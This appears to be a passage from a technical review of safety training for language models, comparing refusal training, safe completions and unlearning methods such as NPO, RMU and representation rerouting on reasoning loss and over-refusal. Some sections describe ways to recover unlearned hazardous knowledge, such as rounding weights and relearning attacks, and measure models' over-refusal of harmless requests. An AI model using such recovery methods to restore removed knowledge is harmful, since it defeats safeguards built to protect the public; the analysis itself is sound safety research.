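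Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, blame much of the damage on safety examples that differ from what the model would write. To reduce it, they have the model rephrase each example's reasoning and answer before training on them. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions, they use the original text instead.

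The table compares models trained on the original data with models trained the same way on the rewritten data. Before safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 percent accuracy on reasoning and responded safely to 38.3 percent of harmful requests. For s1.1-32B, the figures were 68.4 and 27.6 percent.

| Model and safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
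|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 47.0% | 60.1% | 97.0% | 93.9% |

STAR-1 and R1-ACT are safety datasets with longer reasoning. For the 7B model, rewriting DirectRefusal reduced the loss in reasoning accuracy from 39 points to 9, but rewriting STAR-1 reduced it only from 17 to 14. Rewriting reduced the loss in every case but never eliminated it. The safety scores also depend on the test. Models trained on R1-ACT did well on the three sets of harmful requests in the table but still gave harmful answers to about 40 percent of BeaverTails questions.

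Another result suggests that refusal training need not reduce reasoning accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained only small additions to the 7B model's weights on rewritten DirectRefusal data, safe responses rose to 98.7 percent and reasoning accuracy reached 59.2 percent, slightly above the original model's. The comparison with unrewritten data is less convincing, because training on that data under the same settings left all three safety scores unchanged and may have been too weak to have any effect. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset would have made the comparison fairer.

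They also varied the amount of data. As the number of unrewritten DirectRefusal examples grew through 100, 300 and 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. With the total fixed at 600, increasing the rewritten share from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0 to 66.4 percent. If the first series ended at 600 examples, the same setting gave 16.4 percent in one series and 29.0 in the other, so small differences between runs deserve little weight. The trend is still clear, and answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to the original model's when more of the safety data was rewritten.

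This supports rewriting as a remedy, but not necessarily the explanation. Rewriting makes the text more familiar to the model and also replaces one fixed thought with many different ones. The variety could account for part of the benefit.

The model learned to refuse from far fewer examples than the datasets contain. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised safe responses from 38.3 to 89.3 percent, and ten STAR-1 examples raised them to 98.2 percent, about as high as the full set did. Xie and colleagues infer that training mostly activates knowledge of harm the model already has. Reasoning kept deteriorating as the data grew, so a sweep of dataset size should start at a few examples.

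However, training on fewer examples did not prevent over-refusal. The original model answered all the harmless XSTest prompts. It answered 49.8 percent after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples and 51.8 percent after training on ten. With R1-ACT, it answered 81.2 percent after training on the full dataset but only 43.8 percent after training on ten examples. Those ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, while the full dataset also trains the model to judge some requests harmless. These figures are for unrewritten data, so they don't show whether rewriting reduces over-refusal.

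### Protecting reasoning during reinforcement learning

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid capability loss with reinforcement learning. After a short supervised stage with 100 examples, a grader rewards the model for recognising the risk in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer consistent with that reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. Weighting one of these rewards four times as heavily as the others made training unstable, so a larger safety weight did not simply strengthen the intervention.

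The model trains on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems at the same time. At each step, the algorithm computes a gradient for safety, *g*<sub>s</sub>, and one for reasoning, *g*<sub>r</sub>. A gradient is the list of weight changes that would raise a loss fastest, and the algorithm moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces the safety gradient with

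*g*′<sub>s</sub> = *g*<sub>s</sub> − (⟨*g*<sub>s</sub>, *g*<sub>r</sub>⟩ / ‖*g*<sub>r</sub>‖²) *g*<sub>r</sub>

For example, let *g*<sub>s</sub> be (3, −4) and *g*<sub>r</sub> be (0, 2). Their inner product is −8 and ‖*g*<sub>r</sub>‖² is 4, so the new safety gradient is (3, −4) + 2 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). This removes the component that would have harmed reasoning. The guarantee holds for very small steps and for the reasoning problems used to compute the gradient. Larger steps can still do harm, and so can conflicts with abilities those problems don't cover.

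On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8 percent. The drop was larger on one of those tests, LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 programming problems, where the score fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. The five-test average rose slightly for the 1.5B and 14B versions.

The gradient correction seems to explain little of why the capability loss was small. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 percent on MATH-500 instead of 93.1, and 32.5 percent on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7, a difference of two problems. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward also lost only 3.8 points on the capability average. Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own responses, may therefore do more than the correction to keep the loss small.

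Over-refusal was a larger problem. Sun and colleagues trained one version with additional harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and one without them. The table gives the average false-refusal rate on three tests, including XSTest, and the average safe-response rate on two sets of harmful requests.

| 7B model | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
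| Unmodified | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| SAVeR² without harmless look-alikes | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless look-alikes | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Adding the look-alikes halved over-refusal but lowered safety by 3 points. The safety scores published alongside the reasoning results match those of the version without look-alikes, which refused nearly half of the harmless test requests. The evidence that the loss in reasoning accuracy is negligible therefore seems to come from that version. It is unclear whether the version with fewer false refusals also kept its reasoning accuracy.

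Refusal training probably doesn't have to reduce reasoning accuracy, since two different approaches nearly eliminated the loss in some settings. But neither has been shown to achieve high safety, intact reasoning and low over-refusal in the same model.

### How the mix of requests changes the best setting

The best operating point also depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose a mild setting answers 5 percent of harmful requests and refuses 1 percent of harmless ones, while a strict setting answers 1 percent of harmful requests and refuses 4 percent of harmless ones. These are the expected results for 100,000 requests, all invented:

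| Share of requests that are harmful | Mild: harmful answered / harmless refused | Strict: harmful answered / harmless refused | Extra false refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 / 999 | 1 / 3,996 | 749 |
| 1% | 50 / 990 | 10 / 3,960 | 74 |
| 10% | 500 / 900 | 100 / 3,600 | 7 |

If the developer considers one harmful answer as bad as 100 false refusals, the mild setting is better at 0.1 percent and the strict one at 1 and 10 percent. In general, the strict setting is better when

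*C* × *q* × (fall in harmful compliance) > (1 − *q*) × (rise in false refusals)

where *q* is the harmful share and *C* is the number of false refusals that equal one harmful answer. With *C* = 100, the two settings break even at a harmful share of about 0.74 percent. A service that might reveal how to make a biological weapon would need a far higher *C* than one whose worst answers are rude.

An evaluator can't use benchmark rates directly in this formula, because the harmless requests in XSTest and similar tests are chosen to look harmful. Most real requests don't look harmful, and a model may refuse almost none of them. The evaluator needs separate false-refusal rates for ordinary and harmful-looking requests, weighted by how often each type occurs.

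Leaving the harmless look-alikes out of SAVeR² raised false refusals by 25.3 points and lowered unsafe responses by 2.9 points. That is about 9 extra false refusals for each unsafe response prevented if harmful requests and look-alikes are equally common, and about 850 if 1 percent of such requests are harmful. Sun and colleagues rank methods by the harmonic mean of safety and the share of harmless requests answered. This measure favours the version with look-alikes but doesn't account for how common each kind of request is.

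### Better results on both axes at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o1 reasoning models to apply written safety policies. The developers started with a model trained to be helpful, without safety data. They put the relevant policy in its prompt, had it reason about the policy and respond, and then removed the policy from the prompts. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model to recall the policy when it was not in the prompt. The developers then used reinforcement learning with a grader that could see the policies.

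OpenAI plotted accuracy on harmless XSTest prompts against resistance to StrongREJECT jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past refusal. The o1 models advanced the frontier of this tradeoff relative to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This shows that a model can improve on both measures, but because the comparison was between different models, it doesn't separate the effect of deliberative alignment from that of o1's stronger reasoning. Neither axis measures capability loss on ordinary tasks.

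Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a more closely matched baseline to test safe completions. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data for the rest of training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned safe completions. The reward for safe completions is helpfulness multiplied by safety, so a clearly dangerous answer earns 0 however helpful it is. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in much more than safety training.

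The evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. An automated grader judged whether each response was safe and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues plotted the two measures separately for harmless, ambiguous and malicious prompts. In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on ambiguous prompts. Safety stayed similar on harmless and malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones.

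The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts partly reflects the scoring scale, which gives 1 for a bare refusal, 2 for general safety advice and 3 for a concrete safe alternative. The smaller gain on harmless prompts is better evidence that over-refusal fell. The averages also include only safe responses, so the two models' scores can cover different sets of responses.

Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policies. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. In paired comparisons, they found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 percent of the time. These results suggest that the safe-completion model is more helpful and no less safe. They don't measure the safety tax, because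 the prompts didn't test mathematics or coding.

A separate test used 620 biology prompts, some dangerous and some that only appeared dangerous. In the controlled comparison, safe completions matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Among the released models, 42.7 percent of o3's responses graded unsafe posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's.

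## Unlearning with losses on the model's outputs

Unlike refusal training, unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The earliest methods for language models try to do so by making the text of the forget set improbable. They fine-tune the model on a forgetting term plus a weighted retaining term, both computed from its output probabilities:

*L* = *L*<sub>f</sub> + λ*L*<sub>r</sub>

The methods differ mainly in the forgetting term *L*<sub>f</sub>.

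### Four forgetting terms

Gradient ascent sets *L*<sub>f</sub> = ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of a whole answer from the forget set, and leaves out the retaining term. This loss has no minimum. Lowering *p* from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−20</sup> reduces it as much as lowering *p* from 1 to 10<sup>−10</sup>, although at 10<sup>−10</sup> the model already almost never produces the answer. As in refusal training, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability, but here it lowers the score. The push is therefore weak while the token is likely and approaches full strength as the token becomes improbable. Continued training ruins the model's other outputs too, because they depend on the same weights as the forgotten text.

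Gradient difference uses the same forgetting term and adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. This slows the damage but doesn't rule it out. The forgetting term, unlike the retain loss, has no lower bound, so a large enough drop in it outweighs any rise in the retain loss.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares *p* with *p*<sub>0</sub>, the probability that the original model gave the same answer:

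*L*<sub>f</sub> = (2/β) ln(1 + (*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>)

As *p* approaches zero, so does this loss. Its gradient is the gradient of ln *p* multiplied by a weight

*w* = 2(*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup> / (1 + (*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>)

which is 1 at the start of training and fades as the model forgets.

| *p*/*p*<sub>0</sub> | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
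| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 10<sup>−10</sup> | 1 | 0.18 | almost 0 |
| 10<sup>−20</sup> | 1 | 0.02 | almost 0 |

A 50-token answer reaches a ratio of 10<sup>−10</sup> when each token's probability falls by only 37 percent. Longer answers reach any given ratio sooner, so NPO stops lowering their probability earlier.

SimNPO, the simplified form, removes this dependence on length. It replaces *p*/*p*<sub>0</sub> with the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so it doesn't need the original model. The push to unlearn an answer now fades when its tokens are improbable in absolute terms, so an answer that was already improbable before unlearning gets little push from the start.

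NPO's fading gradient slows collapse but does not prevent it. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, a Qwen model that had undergone NPO solved no school mathematics problems.

*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a gradient correction like SAVeR²'s to unlearning. Before each update, it removes the part of the forgetting step that overlaps with the retain gradients, whether or not the two conflict. Adding this correction to SimNPO improved a measure of forgetting on the TOFU benchmark by up to 62 percent and the matching measure of retention by up to 31 percent. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the correction lowered accuracy by only 0.36 percent. Its guarantee has the same limits as SAVeR²'s.

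### Settings that act as strength

More training steps, a higher learning rate and a smaller λ make unlearning stronger. NPO also gets stronger as β falls, and becomes gradient ascent in the limit as β approaches zero. SimNPO adds a weight on the forgetting term and a margin that keeps that term acting for longer.

The symbols for the loss weights are not standard. Shkabrii and colleagues multiply the forgetting term by λ, so a larger λ means more forgetting in their method. Anyone reporting a sweep over a weight should state which term it multiplies.

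A stronger intervention isn't necessarily more selective. When Chew and colleagues plotted nine methods across their search space, many settings lowered accuracy on the forget set and the retain set by the same amount. The best methods lowered forget-set accuracy much more than retain-set accuracy, but only after a separate search for each method.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks dominate this research.

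| Test | What the model should forget | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions about each | Answers like those of a model that never saw these authors, and intact answers about the other authors, real authors and world facts |
| MUSE | 889 BBC news articles, or four of the seven Harry Potter books | No better than a model trained without these texts at continuing their passages or answering questions about them, and intact answers about retained texts |
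| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | Accuracy near 25 percent, the level of guessing, and intact general knowledge |

In TOFU and MUSE, developers first fine-tune a model on both the forget set and the retain set. They can therefore train a second model on the retain set alone and use it as the target for unlearning. On the smallest TOFU task, Shkabrii and colleagues found that this retrained model still reproduced 41 percent of the words in the correct answers, so a method that reduces the overlap to zero overshoots the target. The overlap remains because some words are common to many answers, and because the model correctly answered questions about one author's gender and birthplace without training on data about that author.

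TOFU's original score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models behave differently. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved this score to an appendix because it was very sensitive and its values were often very low. Other papers have since used the same name for simpler measures, and for some of these a lower value is better.

The retaining term can also distort the utility axis. On TOFU, some models unlearned with NPO scored higher on utility than the original model after training on retain-set answers that also appear in the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues' cap on utility stops such gains from enlarging the area under the frontier, but the gains can still hide a loss elsewhere in the utility average.

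### Inserted facts and pretrained facts

TOFU and MUSE measure the removal of facts that fine-tuning has just added. WMDP measures the removal of knowledge that a model gained in its general training, which is closer to what a developer worried about misuse needs. Removing newly added facts may be much easier.

Chew and colleagues compared unlearning of inserted and pretrained knowledge in two models that take images and text. They paired real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, taught the models the invented items by fine-tuning, and then applied NPO to both kinds with identical settings. The inserted knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly in both models.

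They also offer a theoretical reason. A developer can remove inserted facts at no cost to older knowledge by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained facts have no such earlier state. If γ is the required fall in the score on the target, then under their assumptions the score on other knowledge falls by at least

μγ²/(2*K*²) − ε<sub>0</sub>γ/*K*

where *K*, μ and ε<sub>0</sub> are constants. One way to read the bound is that forgetting by γ requires moving the weights a distance of at least γ/*K*, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. The bound is positive only when γ exceeds 2*K*ε<sub>0</sub>/μ, so it doesn't prove that every small act of forgetting has a price. The first half of the argument is also kinder to fine-tuned facts than TOFU is. TOFU's retained authors entered the model in the same fine-tuning run as the forgotten ones, and going back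 would lose both.

The way a fact appears in the training text also affects how easily it can be unlearned. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same facts in different wordings. Facts learned from several paraphrases were easier to unlearn, while facts that shared a chunk of text with retained content were harder. Pretraining data contains many facts of both kinds, so this result alone doesn't predict whether inserted or pretrained facts should be easier to unlearn.

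Another problem with fine-tuned facts, which Ren and colleagues point out, is that models tend to lose recently learned material during any further training, so part of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on unrelated text for the same number of steps would show how much.

### Recent frontiers

Shkabrii and colleagues compared their own method, PINT, with six others, including gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO. PINT had the largest average area under the frontier. Strictly speaking, it is representation engineering, because it makes the last layer's activations statistically independent of the tokens that should follow.

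The average hides large differences between measures of forgetting. On the news articles in MUSE, every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the articles as poorly as the retrained model did. The same runs lost far less utility when forgetting was measured by word-for-word reproduction. On that measure, PINT reached the retrained model's level with 91 percent of utility intact, and plain gradient ascent did so with 83 percent. Stopping a model from reciting an article is evidently easier than making it forget what the article reported.

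PINT lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0 to 27.6 percent, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. That is a very good tradeoff, though both tests are multiple choice.

To make a model forget a real person, such as Stephen King, *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tunes it to refuse questions about that person. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward refusals of those questions and normal answers to matching questions about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, scored by word overlap with correct answers. PPO and Reinforce++ are reinforcement learning algorithms.

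| Method | Questions about the person to forget (lower is better) | Questions about neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 73.9 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 64.2 |

RULE makes a model forget more but retain less than SimNPO does. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the matching questions about other people with unrelated ones, the retained score fell to 23.6 because the model refused almost everything.

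They also computed the area under the frontier after discarding points below a minimum retained score. RULE had the largest area at every minimum from 0.4 to 0.7. The areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO dropped to zero once the minimum reached 0.6. This seems inconsistent with the table, where both methods retain well over 0.7, and the paper doesn't explain it. Perhaps the area covers only the stretch between surviving points, so a method with one surviving point would get zero however good that point was. Under the definition Shkabrii and colleagues use, a single point has its own area. A zero here is therefore weak evidence that a method has no usable setting.

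RULE's training target is a refusal, so its low scores say little about whether the knowledge has left the weights.

### What a perplexity cap hides

In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of training examples matters as much as the loss. Deleting one statement achieves little if the model can reconstruct it from others. Their method, GraphSU, links training examples that share names, relations or values, have similar wording, or produce similar gradients. It applies the full forgetting loss to the requested examples and a weaker one to their closest neighbours.

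Leakage is the share of probing prompts, including paraphrases and indirect questions, whose responses closely match the forgotten answer in meaning. On TOFU with GPT-2 Medium, leakage was 46.8 percent with GraphSU, compared with 93.3 percent for the same loss without the neighbours.

Khan and colleagues include only methods with a perplexity of at most 10 on the retain set in their main comparison, but they also list the frontier without this cap. The comparison also includes the unlearning methods DPO and SELU. GRU adjusts the forgetting gradient to protect retention.

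| Point on the full frontier | Leakage | Retain perplexity | Within the cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.9% | 1.24 | Yes |
| SELU | 92.9% | 1.29 | Yes |
| GraphSU | 46.8% | 3.27 | Yes |
| GRU | 38.1% | 79.11 | No |

GRU has the lowest leakage overall, but at a perplexity that few developers would tolerate. GraphSU has the lowest leakage among the methods that meet the perplexity cap, and Khan and colleagues report that this holds for any cap from 5 to 50. A cap of 3 would have excluded GraphSU, and the lowest remaining leakage would have been SELU's 92.9 percent. Because the ranking depends on the cap the evaluator chooses, there is reason to publish the whole list.

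A fixed perplexity cap is also stricter for some models than for others. With Llama 3.2 3B, every method had a perplexity below 2, so the cap excluded none of them. GraphSU's perplexity of 1.96 was nearly twice the 1.05 of two competitors, a difference that a limit set relative to the unmodified model might have caught. Perplexity also misses some damage altogether. On GPT-2 Medium, GraphSU reduced the word-overlap score for answers to retained questions from 72.6 to 42.4, while perplexity stayed well below the cap.

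### Forgetting, recovery and reasoning together

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning with indirect questions. A model may fail to state Tom Cruise's nationality and still name the continent his country is on. The benchmark uses questions with six logical structures of this kind to test six unlearning methods on three models. The paper defines forget quality as the share of its original accuracy that the model has lost. For Llama 3.1 8B after NPO, forget quality was 71.9 percent on direct questions, 31.4 percent when the model could reach the answer by eliminating alternatives, and 26.8 percent when it had to reason backwards from a false consequence.

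The benchmark also tests three ways of recovering forgotten answers: sampling several responses, repeating key words from the question, and rounding the weights to fewer digits. In the Llama model, rounding alone recovered 82 percent of the answers to direct questions that NPO had suppressed, and 86 percent of those that gradient ascent had suppressed. Unlearning with a small learning rate and a retaining term changes each weight very little, and rounding can erase such small changes, so a gentle setting that looks excellent on the frontier may be especially easy to undo.

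Qian and colleagues then plotted forget quality, resistance to the most successful recovery method, and performance on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. No method did well on all three. PALU makes the model's leading guesses for the first tokens of an answer about equally likely. On questions about real-world facts, it gave Llama 3.1 8B a forget quality of 93.0 percent and a resistance of 87.1 percent, but the model's BBH performance fell to 49.9 percent of the original. RMU preserved 99.2 percent of BBH performance but had low forget quality and low resistance.

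The 93.0 percent figure warrants some caution because a separate breakdown of PALU's results on the same model, which doesn't name its dataset, has no question type above 80.6 percent. The plots also give only one result for each combination of method, model and dataset, so they don't show whether a weaker version of PALU would have kept most of the forgetting with less capability loss. The evidence therefore supports a trade-off at the tested settings but doesn't prove that all three goals are incompatible.

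### What a low forgetting score can mean

A model can fail a test of hazardous knowledge because it lost that knowledge, lost the whole surrounding subject, or no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) separates these cases by testing each model on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material the model should retain, and general text from Wikipedia. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP. The accuracy columns show the loss as a share of the original accuracy, and the perplexity columns show the ratio to the original model's perplexity.

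| Method | Accuracy lost, hazardous questions | Accuracy lost, nearby subjects | Perplexity ratio, nearby text | Perplexity ratio, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 29% | 16% | 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.1 |
| SimNPO | 32% | 23% | 10<sup>29</sup> | 1.1 |
| Gradient difference | 55% | 59% | 10<sup>70</sup> | 10<sup>2</sup> |
| Gradient ascent | 55% | 57% | 10<sup>70</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |

The two gradient methods rank first on forgetting alone, but they reached chance accuracy by destroying the model. NPO and SimNPO had almost no effect on general text, and their accuracy losses look fairly selective. But the perplexity ratios for nearby text show that the models gave practically no probability to ordinary writing on biology and computing. Multiple-choice results on those subjects barely reflected this damage.

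TRIAGE also measures how unlearning changes the loss's sensitivity to each weight. It estimates this sensitivity by squaring the gradient of the loss on a given text, then computes how much the values changed during unlearning. A targeted update should change them most on the forget set. NPO changed them by 6 percent on the forget set and 12 percent on neighbouring text. Of twelve methods, only RMU changed them most on the forget set, by 7 percent compared with 6 percent on neighbouring text.

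These categories describe particular runs, not methods. On the Harry Potter books, NPO changed the values by 13.3 percent for the forget set and 0.03 percent for neighbouring text, which is close to ideal. On TOFU, most methods barely changed the values. They may have failed, or undoing a recent fine-tuning run may take only a slight adjustment. The internal measurement can't distinguish these two explanations. Across the twelve methods on WMDP, the measurement had almost no correlation with how selective the accuracy losses were. It is more useful for choosing which models to test further than for ranking them.

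Ataee and Triantafillou also ran a relearning attack on the WMDP models. Models that unlearning had changed but not broken, including those trained with NPO and SimNPO, regained between 6 and 30 points of accuracy on the hazardous questions. Models trained with gradient ascent or gradient difference regained about 1 point at most, because they had lost most of their capabilities. An evaluator should therefore check that a model can still predict ordinary text before treating low recovery as robustness.

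## Representation engineering: training a model's internal activations

Representation engineering sets a target for the model's activations at a chosen layer, whereas a loss on the model's output specifies only which tokens should become less likely.

### RMU: pushing hazardous text to a fixed point

RMU, the unlearning method of Li, Pan and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let *x* be the original model's activation for a token and *x*′ the activation in the model being trained. The two loss terms are

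*L*<sub>f</sub> = average of ‖*x*′ − *cu*‖² over the forget set

*L*<sub>r</sub> = average of ‖*x*′ − *x*‖² over the retain set

and the full loss is *L*<sub>f</sub> + α*L*<sub>r</sub>. Here *u* is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then fixed, and *c* is the norm that activations on hazardous text should reach. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

Li, Pan and colleagues found that later layers process early activations poorly when their norm is very large. In the theoretical explanation by Dang, Pham and colleagues, moving the activations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in every token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

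In the original experiments from 2024, Zephyr 7B correctly answered 63.7 percent of WMDP's biology questions, 44.0 percent of its cybersecurity questions and 58.1 percent of MMLU before unlearning. It scored 7.33 on MT-Bench, which grades conversation from 1 to 10. The table shows how far each score fell after unlearning. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are older unlearning methods.

| Method | Fall in biology (target) | Fall in cybersecurity (target) | Fall in MMLU (loss) | Fall in MT-Bench (loss) |
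|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.5 points | 15.8 points | 1.0 point | 0.23 |
| SCRUB | 19.9 points | 4.7 points | 6.9 points | 5.90 |
| SSD | 13.5 points | 9.0 points | 17.4 points | 1.85 |
| LLMU | 4.2 points | 4.5 points | 13.4 points | 6.33 |

RMU outperformed all three alternatives, reducing accuracy to 31 percent on hazardous biology and 28 percent on cybersecurity. It also brought the larger Yi 34B close to chance on both subjects while lowering its MMLU score by 2 points.

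### Representation rerouting: making activations unlike the originals

Zou and colleagues considered RMU's fixed random target for their circuit breakers, but found that *c* needed extensive tuning. Their method, representation rerouting, uses the original activation as the reference instead:

*L* = *c*<sub>s</sub> max(0, cos(*x*, *x*′)) + *c*<sub>r</sub>‖*y* − *y*′‖

where *x* and *x*′ are the original and new activations on harmful text, and *y* and *y*′ those on the retain set. The maximum stops training from pushing the activations further apart than a right angle. At step *t* of *T*, the weights are

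*c*<sub>s</sub> = α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*<sub>r</sub> = α*t*/2*T*

Halfway through training, the weights on the rerouting and retention losses are 0.75α and 0.25α. Since α multiplies both terms, raising it doesn't favour rerouting over retention. To sweep intervention strength, an evaluator should vary the number of steps, the learning rate or the ratio of the two weights.

In 2024, Zou and colleagues found that rerouting cut Mistral 7B's compliance with plainly worded harmful requests from 57.8 to 4.9 percent. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53, and its average on standard capability tests stayed at 65.4. For Llama 3 8B, compliance with these requests fell from 12.4 to 1.2 percent and the capability average from 68.8 to 68.3. Compliance also stayed low under most of the attacks the researchers tried.

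These results each come from a single setting, chosen using validation attacks, so they don't show how capability loss grows with intervention strength. The retain set also included the XSTest prompts, so XSTest is unsuitable for measuring over-refusal in these models.

### Why general ability can survive

RMU's forgetting term and the rerouting term can't fall below zero, whereas gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound. RMU's term reaches zero when the activations equal *cu*, and the rerouting term reaches zero when the activations are at a right angle to the original model's. After that, changing the activations further can't lower either term.

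The retaining term is also stricter than one computed from outputs. It constrains thousands of activation values for each token, whereas the ordinary training loss depends only on the probability of the correct next token. RMU freezes all layers after the chosen one, so if the activations at that layer match the originals on some text, the model's output on that text must match too.

This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that RMU preserved the model's ability to do written mathematics, while NPO destroyed it. But the guarantee covers only text on which the activations stay the same, which may exclude text close to the forget set.

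### Where nearby knowledge is lost

On Zephyr, RMU preserved accuracy on MMLU's college biology and college computer science questions but greatly reduced it on the virology and computer security questions. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, so training did not specifically protect harmless knowledge of virology. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected retain sets on biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them because related text could teach the model the forgotten material again.

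Shkabrii and colleagues trace some of this damage to the loss itself. Up to a constant factor, they split RMU's forgetting term into two parts:

average of ‖*x*′ − *cu*‖² = ‖*m* − *cu*‖² + average of ‖*x*′ − *m*‖²

where *m* is the mean activation over the forget set. Suppose activations were single numbers, with values of 1 and 3 and a target of 10. The left side is (81 + 49)/2 = 65, and the right side is 64 + 1. To remove the last part, every activation has to become the same, and then later layers can't tell one forgotten text from another or recover anything harmless that the activations also carried.

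To test this, they taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them but not their majors. Both RMU and their own method, PINT, brought accuracy on occupations close to the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. RMU also lowered accuracy on majors from 99 to 19 percent, even after a search over layers and settings, while PINT kept it at 97 percent. PINT can preserve the majors because it doesn't require the activations to become identical.

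The experiment is deliberately hard because every question about a person's major contains the same name as the forgotten question. Hazardous and harmless virology overlap in a similar way, though perhaps less completely. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that such damage can be expected more generally, because a model that stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions must make concepts share directions, and moving one can disturb others. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to limit the overlap by moving only the dimensions that matter most for the forget set.

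Methods that act on internal representations do not always preserve general ability better than other methods. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B forget real people. Two representation methods, LUNAR and ReGLU, raised perplexity on harmless text by 33 and 51 percent, while SimNPO raised it by only 1 percent. However, the SimNPO model still named the person in 73 percent of its responses, compared with 2 percent for ReGLU, so its perplexity rose little partly because it had forgotten little. More forgetting does not explain LUNAR's larger increase, because OPT-OUT named the person less often than LUNAR did and raised perplexity by only 1 percent. Each of these baselines was tested at only one setting, and testing more settings might change the ranking.

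### What happens as the strength changes

RMU gets stronger as *c* rises and as α falls, and the layer also matters. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the trained layers and *c* separately. Published values don't transfer easily. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a *c* of 80 with the target at layer 15, while *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) uses 400 at layer 3. As with steering vectors, dividing *c* by the average norm of the original activations would make values easier to compare.

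The meaning of α also varies between papers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* multiplies the retaining term by α and the forgetting term by 1 − α. An α of 0.9992 in this formula would match the original RMU code's default ratio of 1,200 between the retaining and forgetting weights.

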